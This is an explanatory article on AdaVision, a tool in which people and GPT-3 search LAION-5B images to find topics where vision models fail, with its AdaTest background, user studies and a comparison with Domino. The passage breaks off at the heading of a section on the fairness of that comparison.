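# AdaVision: adaptive testing of computer vision models

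## What problem does AdaVision address, and what did it take from AdaTest?

AdaVision is a method and an open-source tool for finding groups of images on which a computer vision model keeps failing. A person describes in words the kind of picture to test, an image search model fetches matching pictures from the web, and the person marks the ones the vision model got wrong. A language model suggests further kinds of picture to try. Irena Gao, Gabriel Ilharco, Scott Lundberg and Marco Tulio Ribeiro introduced the method in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, which they posted in December 2022 and presented in October 2023 at ICCV, a major computer vision conference. Gao, then a student at Stanford, did part of the work in 2022 as an intern at Microsoft Research, under Ribeiro's supervision. Ribeiro and Lundberg had already built AdaTest, a tool for testing models that process text,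 and AdaVision's code began as a copy of AdaTest's.

AdaVision tests three kinds of vision model. An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, usually by giving each class a probability. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A captioning model describes a picture in a sentence.

Developers usually judge such models by their average score on a held-out set of images, which were not used in training. This average can hide failures on rare kinds of images. Suppose a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 held-out images right, but misses all 50 that show a stop sign in snow. Fixing those 50 errors would raise its score only from 90 to 90.5 percent, which few people would notice. If the set contained no snowy stop signs, the score wouldn't measure how well the classifier handles them.

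*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a real case from medicine. A search for hidden groups in the data found that accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across them, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes such as race. Differences in how common the condition was in each group may explain some of the wider range, but the researchers found that they could not explain all of it. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) links such failures to shortcuts, such as relying on image artefacts peculiar to one site. It adds that the categories developers have on record often do not match the groups on which models fail, so someone has to search for those groups.

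### Tests, topics and bugs

AdaVision's vocabulary comes from AdaTest. A *test* is one input together with what the model under examination, the *target model*, should do with it; in AdaVision the input is an image. A *topic* is a group of tests that share an idea a person can name, such as "stop sign in snow". A *bug* is a topic on which the target model fails far more often than it does on images in general. Gao and colleagues put this as an inequality, which in words reads:

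failure rate on images of the topic ≫ failure rate on images in general

The sign ≫ means "much greater than". A single misread photograph is therefore not a bug, and a model that is equally poor at everything has no bugs. There is no fixed threshold, so deciding what counts as "much greater" takes judgement.

The comparison matters more here than the absolute rate. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used nearly the same inequality at about the same time, except that they compared images within a single class. They tested ResNet-50, a common classifier, which failed on 0.48 percent of computer-generated photographs of flies. The rate was 4.11 percent, about nine times as high, when the fly sat on a flower. A search limited to topics with failure rates above 10 percent would have missed this difference.

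### From CheckList to AdaTest

The approach began with text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a procedure for testing language models much as engineers test software, by feeding in small cases that exercise one ability and checking the output. The tester works through a list of abilities, such as handling negation or the order of events, and writes templates by hand for each. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing yields "I didn't love the food" and many similar sentences, all of which a model should recognise as negative.

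Sentiment analysis models, which judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, did badly on these templates. Two research models correctly classified more than 91 percent of the held-out sentences containing a negation, but still failed simple negation templates. Three commercial models misclassified at least nine in ten sentences that ended with the negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

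CheckList also helped people who had not designed it. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours, including instructions, to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs they thought worth fixing. Those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2, so most of the gain came from the list.

CheckList is also limited here, because a template exposes only the problems its writer thought of. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the commercial sentiment models on sentences such as "I am a black woman", which the models correctly rated neutral. They warned that passing did not make the models fair, just "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

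In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) started with CheckList sentences about identity that had revealed no failures. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI large language model, to write more. After one round, they found a failure in Microsoft's commercial model, which rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

AdaTest's *testing loop* produced that sentence. The program picks about seven tests from the current topic and puts them into a prompt. Tests that the target model fails or nearly fails go towards the end, where they most influence what GPT-3 writes. GPT-3 continues the list, typically 25 to 150 times. The program runs the target model on every new sentence and sorts the results with the most likely failures first, and the person reads only the top few. The person accepts the valid tests and throws out the rest. For example, "I am tired of being silenced"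 is negative, so a model that labels it negative is correct. The person also sorts the accepted tests into subtopics, such as race or immigration. Accepted tests then go into the next prompt, and the loop repeats.

Both tools are called "adaptive" because the failures found so far determine what to test next. In one user's session, for example, the target model correctly had no confidence that "This is not good" was positive. Its confidence rose to 0.28 for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 0.6 for a similar sentence about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which is a plain error. Few people would have thought of that last sentence unprompted. GPT-3 writes the tests because it is faster than a person, but it often produces invalid ones, so a person checks them and can see at a glance whether each is fair.

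### How much faster people found failures

Ribeiro and Lundberg measured the gain in two studies. In one, ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tested a commercial sentiment model and GPT-2, an older language model used here to suggest the next word. For each task they had eight minutes and four sample tests that the model passed. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Ribeiro and Lundberg had built a matching interface for CheckList to make the comparison fair. A participant found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

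The other study recruited 24 people in the United States with no background in programming or data science, half progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political statements that a content moderation model would flag as toxic. Each spent five minutes with an improved version of Dynabench, a platform on which people write inputs by hand to fool a model, and then ten minutes with AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, but they always used it second, after some practice on the model. Ribeiro and Lundberg put a loose upper bound of 2.5 times on the effect of practice, which would still leave AdaTest a roughly fourfold advantage.

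It also mattered who wrote the tests. When participants wrote tests on behalf of the opposite political camp, reviewers from that camp approved them half as often as tests written by the camp's own members.

Both headline figures are counts of individual failing sentences. Ribeiro and Lundberg removed invalid tests and near-duplicates from the expert count, but different sentences can still expose the same bug, so "five times as many failures" doesn't necessarily mean five times as many bugs.

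### Repairing a model and testing it again

AdaTest's *debugging loop* begins once a tester has collected enough failures. The tester fine-tunes the target model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, here the tests with their correct answers. The tester also includes some of the original training data so that the model does not lose what it had learned. Then the tester runs the testing loop again on the repaired model. The old tests cannot check the repair, because the model has now trained on them and may pass them without having learned much else.

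The retest matters because a first repair often goes too far. Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a sentiment model, to stop it from rating neutral statements about immigration as negative. This worked, but the model also began to rate nearly everything about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban", for which the correct rating in the test was negative. A new round of testing revealed this error, and fine-tuning on both sets of sentences corrected both problems.

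To see how general the pattern was, they borrowed CheckList's test suites for sentiment and duplicate questions, and counted a topic as failed when the model got more than 20 percent of its tests wrong. Before any repair, the models failed 11 of 39 sentiment topics and 22 of 53 duplicate-question topics. AdaTest's repairs took three or four rounds on average and about 42 to 56 tests per topic. In the vast majority of cases, they fixed the targeted topics and some others without breaking any that had worked. Repairs with 50 CheckList examples per topic often broke other topics. CheckList's repetitive templates might explain this, but models fine-tuned on the first round of AdaTest's more varied data also tended to break topics, which is decent evidence that the later rounds matter.

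A team at a large software company had the same problem with a model that identifies tasks in emails and meeting notes. After the model learned to label "the experiment will be run next week" as a task, it also mislabeled "the event will be attended by the dean" as one. The team caught this error in the next round. Microsoft's published account says the team had spent three months bringing the model to an F1 score (a measure that balances missed tasks against false alarms) of 0.66 on unseen data, and then raised it to 0.77 in about four hours with AdaTest. According to the same account, some other shortcut may survive several rounds. Gao and colleagues ran only one round when they repaired vision models.

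### From sentences to photographs

Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) describe AdaTest's weaknesses in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. The tester still has to come up with the first tests and the topics, and can steer GPT-3 only by showing it examples. They also expected GPT-3's suggestions to be less varied than the real world. Their revised version, AdaTest++, added a box where the tester types a request. AdaVision's tester starts in much the same way, with a written description.

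Images posed a more basic obstacle because GPT-3 reads and writes only text. A sentence it generates, such as "I am a racial minority", can go straight into the target model when that model takes text. A vision model needs a photograph, and "stop sign in snow" only names a topic. AdaTest also improves its suggestions by putting accepted tests into the next prompt, which GPT-3 doesn't allow when the tests are images. A tester could search for pictures by hand, but that would bring back the slow work that AdaTest had taken over.

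One solution is to generate the images. Wiles and colleagues used Imagen, a text-to-image model, to produce images of a given class. A captioning model described the ones that the classifier got wrong, and Imagen then generated more from those descriptions to check whether the failure rate rose. Similar failures appeared on real photographs from Google Image Search. This approach needs that check because a classifier's mistake on a generated image may be due to a flaw in the image. Gao and colleagues instead searched for existing images. They kept GPT-3 for suggesting topics and used CLIP, a model that can match written descriptions to images, to find images in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion image-text pairs from the web.

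## How does AdaVision search for failures?

AdaVision searches for failures in two loops. In the *test generation loop*, the tester works on one topic and looks for images that the target model gets wrong. In the *topic generation loop*, GPT-3 proposes new topics and the tester chooses which to try. The published system only retrieves existing images from LAION-5B, despite the name "test generation". *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* mentions an image generator as a possible substitute for LAION-5B but reports no experiments with one.

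### From a topic name to a first batch of images

Suppose a tester wants to know how well an image classifier handles road signs, and types "stop sign". AdaVision passes these words to CLIP, which turns them into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. CLIP also makes embeddings for images. Its developers trained it on captioned pictures so that each picture's arrow would line up better with its own caption's arrow than with those of other captions. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two arrows line up. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

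AdaVision then fetches the images in LAION-5B whose embeddings are most similar to that of "stop sign". Comparing the query with five billion images one by one would be slow, so the search uses an index of precomputed embeddings to find approximately the nearest images without checking most of the collection. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (2025) describes a similar system and attributes its real-time results on large datasets to precomputed embeddings and approximate search.

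This step replaces AdaTest's starting examples, which the tester supplies or the program borrows from neighbouring topics. In AdaVision, the topic's name is enough.

The drawback is that a search can't return a picture that nobody has posted. For a later experiment, Gao and colleagues looked for images matching "a photo of munitions and broom" and found none in LAION-5B, though GPT-3 could easily have written a sentence about the two objects.

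Gao and colleagues consider LAION-5B good for everyday scenes but possibly unsuitable for specialised fields, such as biomedical or satellite imagery. A tester can replace it with any large collection of images, labelled or not. But CLIP's embeddings are probably worse in those fields too, and switching to a hospital's own scans, for example, would not improve them.

Even with everyday scenes, CLIP's results get worse as descriptions become more complex, especially when they contain several relations that change meaning if reversed. "A truck behind a stop sign" and "a stop sign behind a truck" use the same words for different scenes, and CLIP may return pictures of both scenes for either description. The tester then has to remove the wrong ones, which slows testing.

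CLIP may also share a weakness with the target model. If snow covers a stop sign so thoroughly that CLIP's embedding no longer reflects it, a search for "stop sign" is unlikely to return the picture, so the tester will probably miss an image on which the target model may well fail.

### Marking the images

AdaVision runs the target model on the retrieved images and shows each image next to the model's output. The tester marks a few images as pass, fail or off-topic, prioritizing failures. A yield sign would be off-topic, and so would a stop sign printed on a coffee mug if the model is meant for driving.

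The person has more to judge in AdaVision than in AdaTest. In AdaTest, one rule often covers a whole topic, such as that the model should not classify any sentence in it as negative. The program can apply that rule to the model's output and calculate how badly the model fails on each sentence. For AdaVision's image classifiers, the rule is that the predicted label must name something in the picture, so a person has to look at the picture to check.

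The tester can also rename the topic at any point. If the failures so far mostly show snow, the tester might change "stop sign" to "stop sign in snow", and the next search will use the new name.

### Steering the next search towards failures

From the second round on, AdaVision searches with a mixture of the topic's name and up to three images that the tester has already marked as passes or failures. It picks the images at random, but gives each one a score that makes failures more likely:

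score = 1 − y·s

Here y is −1 for a failure and 1 for a pass, and s is the target model's confidence in its output, between 0 and 1. A failure therefore scores 1 + s and a pass scores 1 − s. Scores range from near 0 for a confident correct answer to near 2 for a confident mistake, and no pass scores higher than a failure. AdaVision divides each score by the total to turn the scores into probabilities. The figures below are invented for illustration.

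| Earlier image | Model's label | Result | Confidence | Score | Probability per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign half covered in snow | "mailbox" | fail | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.57 |
| Sign in a snowstorm | "umbrella" | fail | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| Sign on a clear day | "stop sign" | pass | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The scores total 3.35, so the first image has a probability of 1.90 / 3.35, or about 0.57. Some commercial models do not output their confidence, so AdaVision sets s to 1 for every image. Each failure then scores 2 and each pass scores 0, so AdaVision never picks a pass as long as there is at least one failure.

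AdaVision next blends the chosen images' embeddings into one. It gives them random weights that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with every possible combination equally likely. Then it combines this image blend with the embedding of the topic's name through *spherical interpolation*, which finds a point on the arc between two arrows:

query = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] · image blend + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] · topic name

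The angle between the two arrows is θ, and λ sets the mix, from only the image blend at 0 to only the name at 1. If the arrows have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, an even mix (λ = 0.5) gives both a weight of sin 30° / sin 60°, or about 0.577. The query then also has length 1 and lies 30 degrees from each arrow. With λ = 0.25, the weights are 0.816 for the images and 0.299 for the name, and the query lies 15 degrees from the images and 45 from the name. AdaVision picks λ at random between 0 and 1, so some searches stay close to the words "stop sign" and others close to the failures.

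Sixty degrees makes the arithmetic easy, but the angle between a text and a matching image is usually wider. In *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development*, correct matches between a text and an image had cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.38, or angles of roughly 68 to 76 degrees. Correct matches between two images had similarities of 0.7 to 1. CLIP tends to place texts apart from images, even when they are about the same thing.

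If LAION-5B behaves similarly, good matches differ from one another by up to 0.3 in their similarity to an image, but only by up to 0.13 in their similarity to a text. Even with an even mix of the two, how much a picture looks like the earlier failures could therefore affect its rank about twice as much as how well it fits the name. This would help the search home in on failures but could also make it drift away from the topic. The off-topic label offers some protection against that drift.

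The mixed query serves the same purpose as AdaTest's prompt of earlier sentences. Both tools also use randomness to avoid repeating the same searches. Ribeiro and Lundberg added random noise to the scores of AdaTest's candidate sentences, skipped candidates with a probability of 25 percent, and penalised sentences too similar to ones already in the prompt. AdaVision varies its queries by choosing the images, their weights and λ at random.

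AdaVision also discards any new image whose cosine similarity to an earlier pass or failure is above 0.9. Otherwise the tester might see many copies of one popular photograph and count the same mistake repeatedly. The filter probably also removes some different photographs of very similar scenes, since 0.9 falls within the range that the 2025 system found for correct image matches. Losing them matters little because there are billions of other images to choose from.

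### Putting likely failures first

AdaVision still has a batch of unmarked images. It can't sort them by a failure score as AdaTest does, because checking whether a label is right usually requires the tester. It therefore learns to predict the tester's marks.

For each topic, AdaVision trains a *support vector classifier*, a simple method that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, to separate passes from failures. For each test, the classifier receives CLIP embeddings of the image and of the target model's output. Including the output lets the classifier learn that "mailbox" is usually a wrong answer for pictures in this topic, whereas the image alone would only show which kinds of picture tend to fail.

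AdaVision treats distance from the boundary as a measure of certainty, so it puts the most certain failures at the top of the list and the most certain passes at the bottom. If the tester has marked some images as off-topic, AdaVision trains another classifier to recognise such images and moves them to the very end. Training and running the classifiers takes less than a second, so AdaVision does both after every round.

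The tester also sees the predicted pass or fail next to each image, and can skip the predicted passes once the predictions seem accurate enough. This saves time but risks missing failures, because the classifiers learn from only a few marks. For example, the vision model may fail on a sign hidden by ivy for a reason unlike any seen so far, and a classifier trained on snowy signs could easily predict a pass.

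Gao and colleagues compare the loop to climbing a hill, with each round moving towards images that have a higher failure rate. Because the loop seeks out failures, the share of failures among the images a tester sees will usually exceed the topic's true failure rate, so measuring that rate takes a separate sample of images. The loop may also keep finding the same kind of failure. For example, after it finds failures in snow, it may return mostly more images of snow. To find other kinds of failure, the tester needs other topics.

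### Suggesting new topics

AdaVision uses GPT-3 to list unusual situations in which a stop sign might appear, because people can easily mark pictures of stop signs but find it much harder to think of such situations.

AdaVision starts with a set of prewritten prompts that have a gap for a label, such as "List some unexpected places to see a {LABEL}" and "List some types of {LABEL} you wouldn't normally see". Others cover artistic representations, objects of the same shape, and conditions that make the object hard to see. The program fills the gap with one of the target model's classes or a topic the tester has already explored. For "stop sign", GPT-3 might complete the first prompt with a parking garage, a film set or a museum.

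AdaVision then builds a second prompt from these answers and the earlier topics with high failure rates. It puts the topics with the highest rates last, as AdaTest does with the worst failures. If "stop sign in snow" and "stop sign covered in stickers" are at the end, GPT-3 is more likely to suggest other topics where something hides part of the sign.

AdaTest can also suggest topics, by having GPT-3 continue a list of existing topic names. AdaVision adds prewritten prompts, which can suggest topics before the tester has found any failures. These prompts also direct GPT-3 towards conditions that might cause a vision model to fail, such as odd places, unusual varieties and poor visibility.

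The tester reads the suggestions, chooses those that seem interesting and important, and starts the test generation loop on each. The list only needs to contain some good suggestions because the tester can ignore the rest. The tester's choices also keep the search relevant. For example, developers of a model for self-driving cars have little reason to care if it fails on stop signs in oil paintings.

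### The code, and whether it still runs

Users still load AdaVision's code as `adatest`, the name of its parent project. To test a model, a user wraps it in a scorer, a short piece of code that converts the model's output into a standard form. The code includes one scorer each for classifiers, object detectors and captioning models, along with several common models ready to test. The program opens a web page on the user's computer, where topics appear as folders and tests as rows that pair an image with the model's output. It saves the topics and tests to a file.

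AdaVision gets its suggestions from two replaceable components. By default, one searches LAION-5B using the free clip-retrieval package, and the other prompts text-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Gao and colleagues used.

OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 on January 4, 2024, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models. It recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement, but later scheduled that model's shutdown for September 28, 2026. Typing in the name of a newer model may not be enough, because text-davinci-002 used an older interface in which a program sends plain text for the model to continue. OpenAI said in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it had no plans to release new models through that interface. A user would probably have to rewrite the code that suggests topics, or think up topics without help, but the image search doesn't depend on text-davinci-002.

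The image search has its own problem, because the service that clip-retrieval used by default may have been taken down. Replicate's *Automating image collection*, a guide from a company that hosts AI models, explains that clip-retrieval sent its queries by default to a free service run by LAION, the non-profit behind LAION-5B. That service was running in January 2023, when LAION announced an additional index for it in *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023). In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to confirmed or likely images of child sexual abuse. LAION responded by taking down the dataset and everything derived from it that it knew to be accessible, a description that would cover a search index.

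LAION (2024) later removed 2,236 suspect links and released Re-LAION-5B, a version with about 5.5 billion image-text pairs. Researchers can download it after giving their affiliation and agreeing to conditions. The announcement does not mention whether the public search service will return. In it, LAION also strongly advises against using the data in industrial settings, which would rule it out for many companies that want to test a product.

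A user can still build a private index with clip-retrieval's tools. Indexing Re-LAION-5B would be a large undertaking because LAION's datasets contain only links to images (LAION, 2023), so the user would have to download the images and compute their embeddings. A smaller collection is more practical. For example, a company that makes driving software could index photographs from its own cars, which would also be closer to the images its model will receive on the road.

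## Which failures did people find, and did the adaptive search help?

People using AdaVision found repeated failures in three models that were among the strongest available in 2022. They tested the image classifier ViT-H/14 on bananas and brooms. Its top prediction was right about 90 percent of the time for these two classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They also tested the object detector in Google's commercial Cloud Vision API on bicycles and stop signs. The third model, OFA-Huge from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes captions and held the top score on a common captioning benchmark. They tested it on scenes from kitchens and elementary schools.

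### The failures

ViT-H/14 often labeled a banana on a kitchen countertop "microwave", even when the picture had no microwave in it. It also associated witches' hats with the label "cauldron", so it mislabeled pictures of witches on brooms. Gao and colleagues call these spurious correlations, meaning the model relies on something that often appears with an object instead of on the object itself. The cause is probably the training photographs. Most microwaves are in kitchens, so a countertop helps predict the label, but it misleads the model when the picture shows a kitchen without a microwave.

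Cloud Vision missed stop signs and bicycles when snow covered part of them. These cases are hard just because less of the object is visible. Gao and colleagues chose these two categories because they matter for self-driving cars. But Cloud Vision is a general-purpose service, so its failures are weak evidence about the detectors that cars use.

OFA-Huge misidentified oven mitts and made mistakes about musical instruments that people held near their mouths. Gao and colleagues attribute the oven mitt errors to missing knowledge of the world. The instrument errors are harder to classify, but they may reflect another misleading association, since people lift food and toothbrushes to their mouths far more often than flutes. These explanations come from looking at the models' outputs, and there is no count of how common each kind of failure was.

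Misleading associations still cause errors in newer models, though perhaps not these particular ones. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 multiple-choice questions about real images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading association, such as assuming that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. They used human reviewers and follow-up tests to confirm the cause of each error. When they gave the questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o, the best score was 37.9 percent, below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing, even though the same models correctly answered 64 to 85 percent of ordinary questions from the same sources.

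Yang and colleagues selected questions that a strong model got wrong, so a score below chance is less bad than it sounds. Models from other companies also did badly on these questions, though, so the associations are not specific to GPT-4o.

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They made 452 of these pictures and asked nine models released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models correctly said no 40 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for people. The models were right about at least 94 percent of the unedited originals, so they could usually recognise the parts. All nine models were wrong about the same 73 edited pictures.

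This resembles the microwave error, since in both cases the model reports something that would normally be there. But Luo and colleagues built their pictures to contradict what a model would predict, while AdaVision's testers found theirs among existing web images, so this is not a retest of AdaVision's bugs.

### Adaptive search against search by name

A plain image search for "banana on kitchen countertop" might have found the same pictures, so Gao and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether using earlier failures to steer the search, as AdaVision does from the second round on, finds more failures.

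AdaVision used 12 broad topics, fixed in advance. Six were for the classifier, in the form "a photo of a banana", with broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle as the other objects. Six were for the object detector, in the form "a photo of a stop sign on the road", with cyclist, motorcycle, car, person and animal as the other subjects. For each topic, the paper compared the first 100 images from the adaptive search with the first 100 from a search by topic name alone. One author labelled all the images.

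The adaptive search found clearly more failures on average. The models rarely failed on topics this broad, so the search had little advantage at the start, when it had no failures to work from. Once it had found a few, it moved ahead by finding groups of related failures within the topic.

The labelling is a weakness because the adaptive search needs a person to label images as it runs, so the author doing the labelling would likely have known which search had produced each image. The risk of bias is probably modest, since people rarely disagree about whether a picture contains a microwave. A bigger limitation is that the experiment, like AdaTest's studies, counted individual failures rather than bugs.

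### The study with 40 testers

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* also reports a user study, because the experiment had no testers choosing topics or working under time pressure. Gao and colleagues recruited 40 people from universities and industry, all of whom had taken at least one graduate-level course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing.

Each person attended a one-hour video call. After a five-minute introduction, they practised for ten minutes on a category that the study did not use, such as fire hydrants for those testing the object detector. They then did two timed rounds, one with the full version of AdaVision and one with a reduced version. The reduced version had no topic suggestions, did not predict which images would fail, and searched by topic name alone. It still fetched images from LAION-5B and showed the model's output next to each one.

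Participants tested a different category in each round, so they could not reuse what they had learned about the first. Gao and colleagues randomised the order of the two versions and the assignment of categories. This matters because failures may be easier to find in one category than in the other, and people may improve with practice.

The instructions set a strict standard for failure:

- For the classifier, the predicted object had to be absent from the picture. If a banana lay beside a real microwave, "microwave" counted as correct.
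- For the object detector, the model had to miss every bicycle or stop sign in the picture. Finding one of three bicycles was enough to pass.
- For the captioning model, participants imagined a product that describes everyday scenes to visually impaired customers. Only a seriously misleading mistake about an object or action counted. Errors in number, colour, age or gender did not.

Participants looked for as many bugs as they could in their category. A topic counted as a bug once a participant had found 8 or 10 failures in it, depending on the task. Participants then had to move to another topic, so they could not raise their totals by staying with one productive topic.

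| Task | Categories | People | Minutes per round | Failures needed for a bug | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | banana, broom | 16 | 20 | 10 | 0.588 |
| Object detection | bicycle, stop sign | 16 | 15 | 8 | 0.882 |
| Captioning | kitchen, elementary school | 8 | 20 | 10 | 0.967 |

People found close to twice as many failing images with the full version. The last column of the table gives d, a measure of how consistent that gain was. Judging by the published statistics, d appears to be the average gain per person divided by the spread of those gains. If the gains followed a bell curve, a d of 0.588 would mean that about 72 percent of people found more failures with the full version, and the other two values would mean about 81 and 83 percent. All three differences were statistically significant, but the captioning result comes from only eight people.

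People also found more bugs with the full version. Of the 40 people, 28 found at least one bug with it, compared with 16 using the reduced version. Twelve people found two or more bugs with the full version, but only one did with the reduced version. Still, 12 people found no bugs in a whole round with the full version, which suggests that these models were hard to break under such strict rules.

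Participants also said bugs were easier to find with the full version. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the difficulty at 3.05 on average, compared with 4.10 for the reduced version. However, they could see which version gave them more help, which may have influenced their ratings.

In the same survey, 84.6 percent said they "could not have found these bugs using existing error analysis tools" available to them. If nearly everyone answered, that is 33 or 34 people. Only 28 had found a bug with the full version, so at least five of those who agreed had found nothing in that round that met the study's threshold for a bug. The responses are better read as approval of the tool than as a count of bugs that other tools would miss.

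### Which part of AdaVision helped?

The reduced version lacked three aids at once, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. The controlled experiment shows that the adaptive search can help by itself, at least when someone has already chosen the topics, but it did not test the topic suggestions or the sorting of likely failures.

In the survey, 24 of the 34 people who used the suggestions found them helpful for exploring, although an interesting suggestion doesn't necessarily lead to a bug. The suggestions might explain why more people found two or more bugs, since they gave people another topic to test after the first bug. Faster searching could have had the same effect by leaving more time for another topic. To separate these explanations, Gao and colleagues would have needed to remove one aid at a time, and with three tasks and 40 people the groups would have been very small.

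The study's definition of a bug also makes the difference between 28 and 16 harder to interpret. AdaVision normally defines a bug by its failure *rate*, but participants only had to reach a certain *number* of failures. Suppose a model fails on 5 percent of the images in a topic. A participant using plain search would need to see about 200 images to find 10 failures. If adaptive search raised the share of failures among the images shown to 30 percent, about 33 would be enough. The same topic could then count as a bug in one version but not the other, only because the participant using plain search ran out of time. Finding failures sooner is still useful to a tester, but the result does not show that the full version led people to topics with higher failure rates.

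Participants also decided for themselves which images were failures, and only the full version showed them a predicted pass or fail beside each image. A person in a hurry may accept a predicted failure without looking closely, which would inflate the full version's count. The strict definitions reduce this risk, since a missed stop sign is quick to check. Captions are more open to disagreement, because the tester has to decide whether a mistake would seriously mislead someone. A second person could have measured any inflation by judging the images without knowing which version they came from.

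### Why the gain cannot be compared with AdaTest's

AdaVision's gain of about two times is smaller than the five and ten times that Ribeiro and Lundberg reported for AdaTest. The difference is weak evidence about which tool is better, because the people in the comparison conditions had very different amounts of help.

In AdaTest's studies, people in the comparison condition wrote their own sentences or templates. The interface showed the model's output immediately, but a person still had to think of each test. In AdaVision's study, even the reduced version automated the slowest part of the work, because it turned a few typed words into a batch of images with the model's output attached. A closer match for AdaTest's comparison would have had people find photographs themselves and submit them to the model one by one. AdaVision would probably have had a much larger advantage over that method.

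Measuring how many times more failures people find with a tool can become meaningless if they find too few by hand. Ribeiro and Lundberg had one person without technical training test a commercial system that picks out people's names in text. This person found 16 failures with AdaTest and none by hand.

The two studies also had different rules. Experts using AdaTest stayed in one topic throughout each task, so they could keep building on earlier failures. AdaVision's participants had to leave a topic after 8 or 10 failures and start the next with a search by name. This removed the adaptive search's advantage when it had the most failures to work from, which probably made the measured gain smaller.

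## Do the failures hold up on new images, and can fine-tuning fix them?

AdaVision searches for failures, so the share of failures a tester sees doesn't show how often the model fails on a topic. Gao and colleagues measured failure rates on new images for topics people had found with AdaVision and for groups that Domino, an automatic method, had found. They then fine-tuned a classifier on the AdaVision topics to see whether that would fix the failures.

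### How Domino finds groups of errors

Domino performs *slice discovery*, which means it groups a model's errors on an evaluation set and describes each group, or *slice*, in words. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car classifier that does badly on vintage cars.

Domino turns each evaluation image into a CLIP embedding, then clusters the images using both the embeddings and the model's errors, so a cluster should contain similar pictures that the model gets wrong. Gao and colleagues had Domino form 25 candidate clusters for each class and keep the best five. The setting that controls how much the errors count was originally 10, which produced clusters with no errors. Gao and colleagues raised it to 40, as Domino's developers had done for ImageNet. Higher values grouped pictures with too little in common.

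Domino then captions each cluster. The original version generates 250,000 candidate captions by filling the gaps in templates such as "a photo of banana and ___", partly with the language model BERT. It keeps the one whose embedding is most similar to the cluster's. Gao and colleagues also made a variant that captions every picture in the cluster with OFA-Huge, the captioning model from the user study, and keeps the caption closest to the cluster's average.

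### Failure rates on new images

The comparison covered six ImageNet classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. Each method supplied 30 topics, five per class. AdaVision's topics included "banana on kitchen countertop", "witch flying on a broom" and "wine bottle in a suit case".

For each topic, Gao and colleagues searched LAION-5B using only the topic's name and graded the model on the first 50 pictures that fit, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. As in the user study, the model failed only if it named something not in the picture. They tested ViT-H/14 and the older ResNet-50. Domino's topics came from each model's own errors, while all the AdaVision topics came from sessions with ViT-H/14.

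| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |
| Domino with BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino with OFA captions | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| "a photo of" and the class name | 1.33% | 15.7% |

AdaVision's topics therefore still produced failures on new images. ResNet-50 also did poorly on them, although nobody had tested it when choosing the topics, so the failures are not specific to one model.

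ViT-H/14, the stronger model, failed about six times as often on Domino's topics as on plain LAION-5B photographs, and about 21 times as often on AdaVision's. For ResNet-50, Domino's topics had at most 1.6 times the plain rate. Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines, which is true if the baseline is ImageNet, where the two models failed on 11.47 and 23.67 percent of images. But the LAION-5B photographs are a better baseline because they were marked by the same rule as the topics' pictures. On ImageNet, only one label per picture counts as correct, even if the picture shows several objects, so more answers are marked wrong.

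These averages leave out many of Domino's captions. Across the two models, 61.6 percent of the BERT captions and 33.3 percent of the OFA captions were nonsense or did not mention the right object. One read "a photo of skiing at sandal", and another described three oranges and an apple when the class was lemon. A few sensible captions were also left out because LAION-5B had no matching pictures. For ViT-H/14, about 11 BERT captions and 15 OFA captions remained, compared with 30 AdaVision topics. Leaving out the rest favors Domino, since anyone using it would have to sort through them.

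A sensible caption can miss the cause of the failures. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" is a clear description, but ViT-H/14 failed on only 10 percent of new pictures that matched it. AdaVision's users could look at more pictures of a topic and rename it if its name had little to do with the failures.

### How fair was the comparison?

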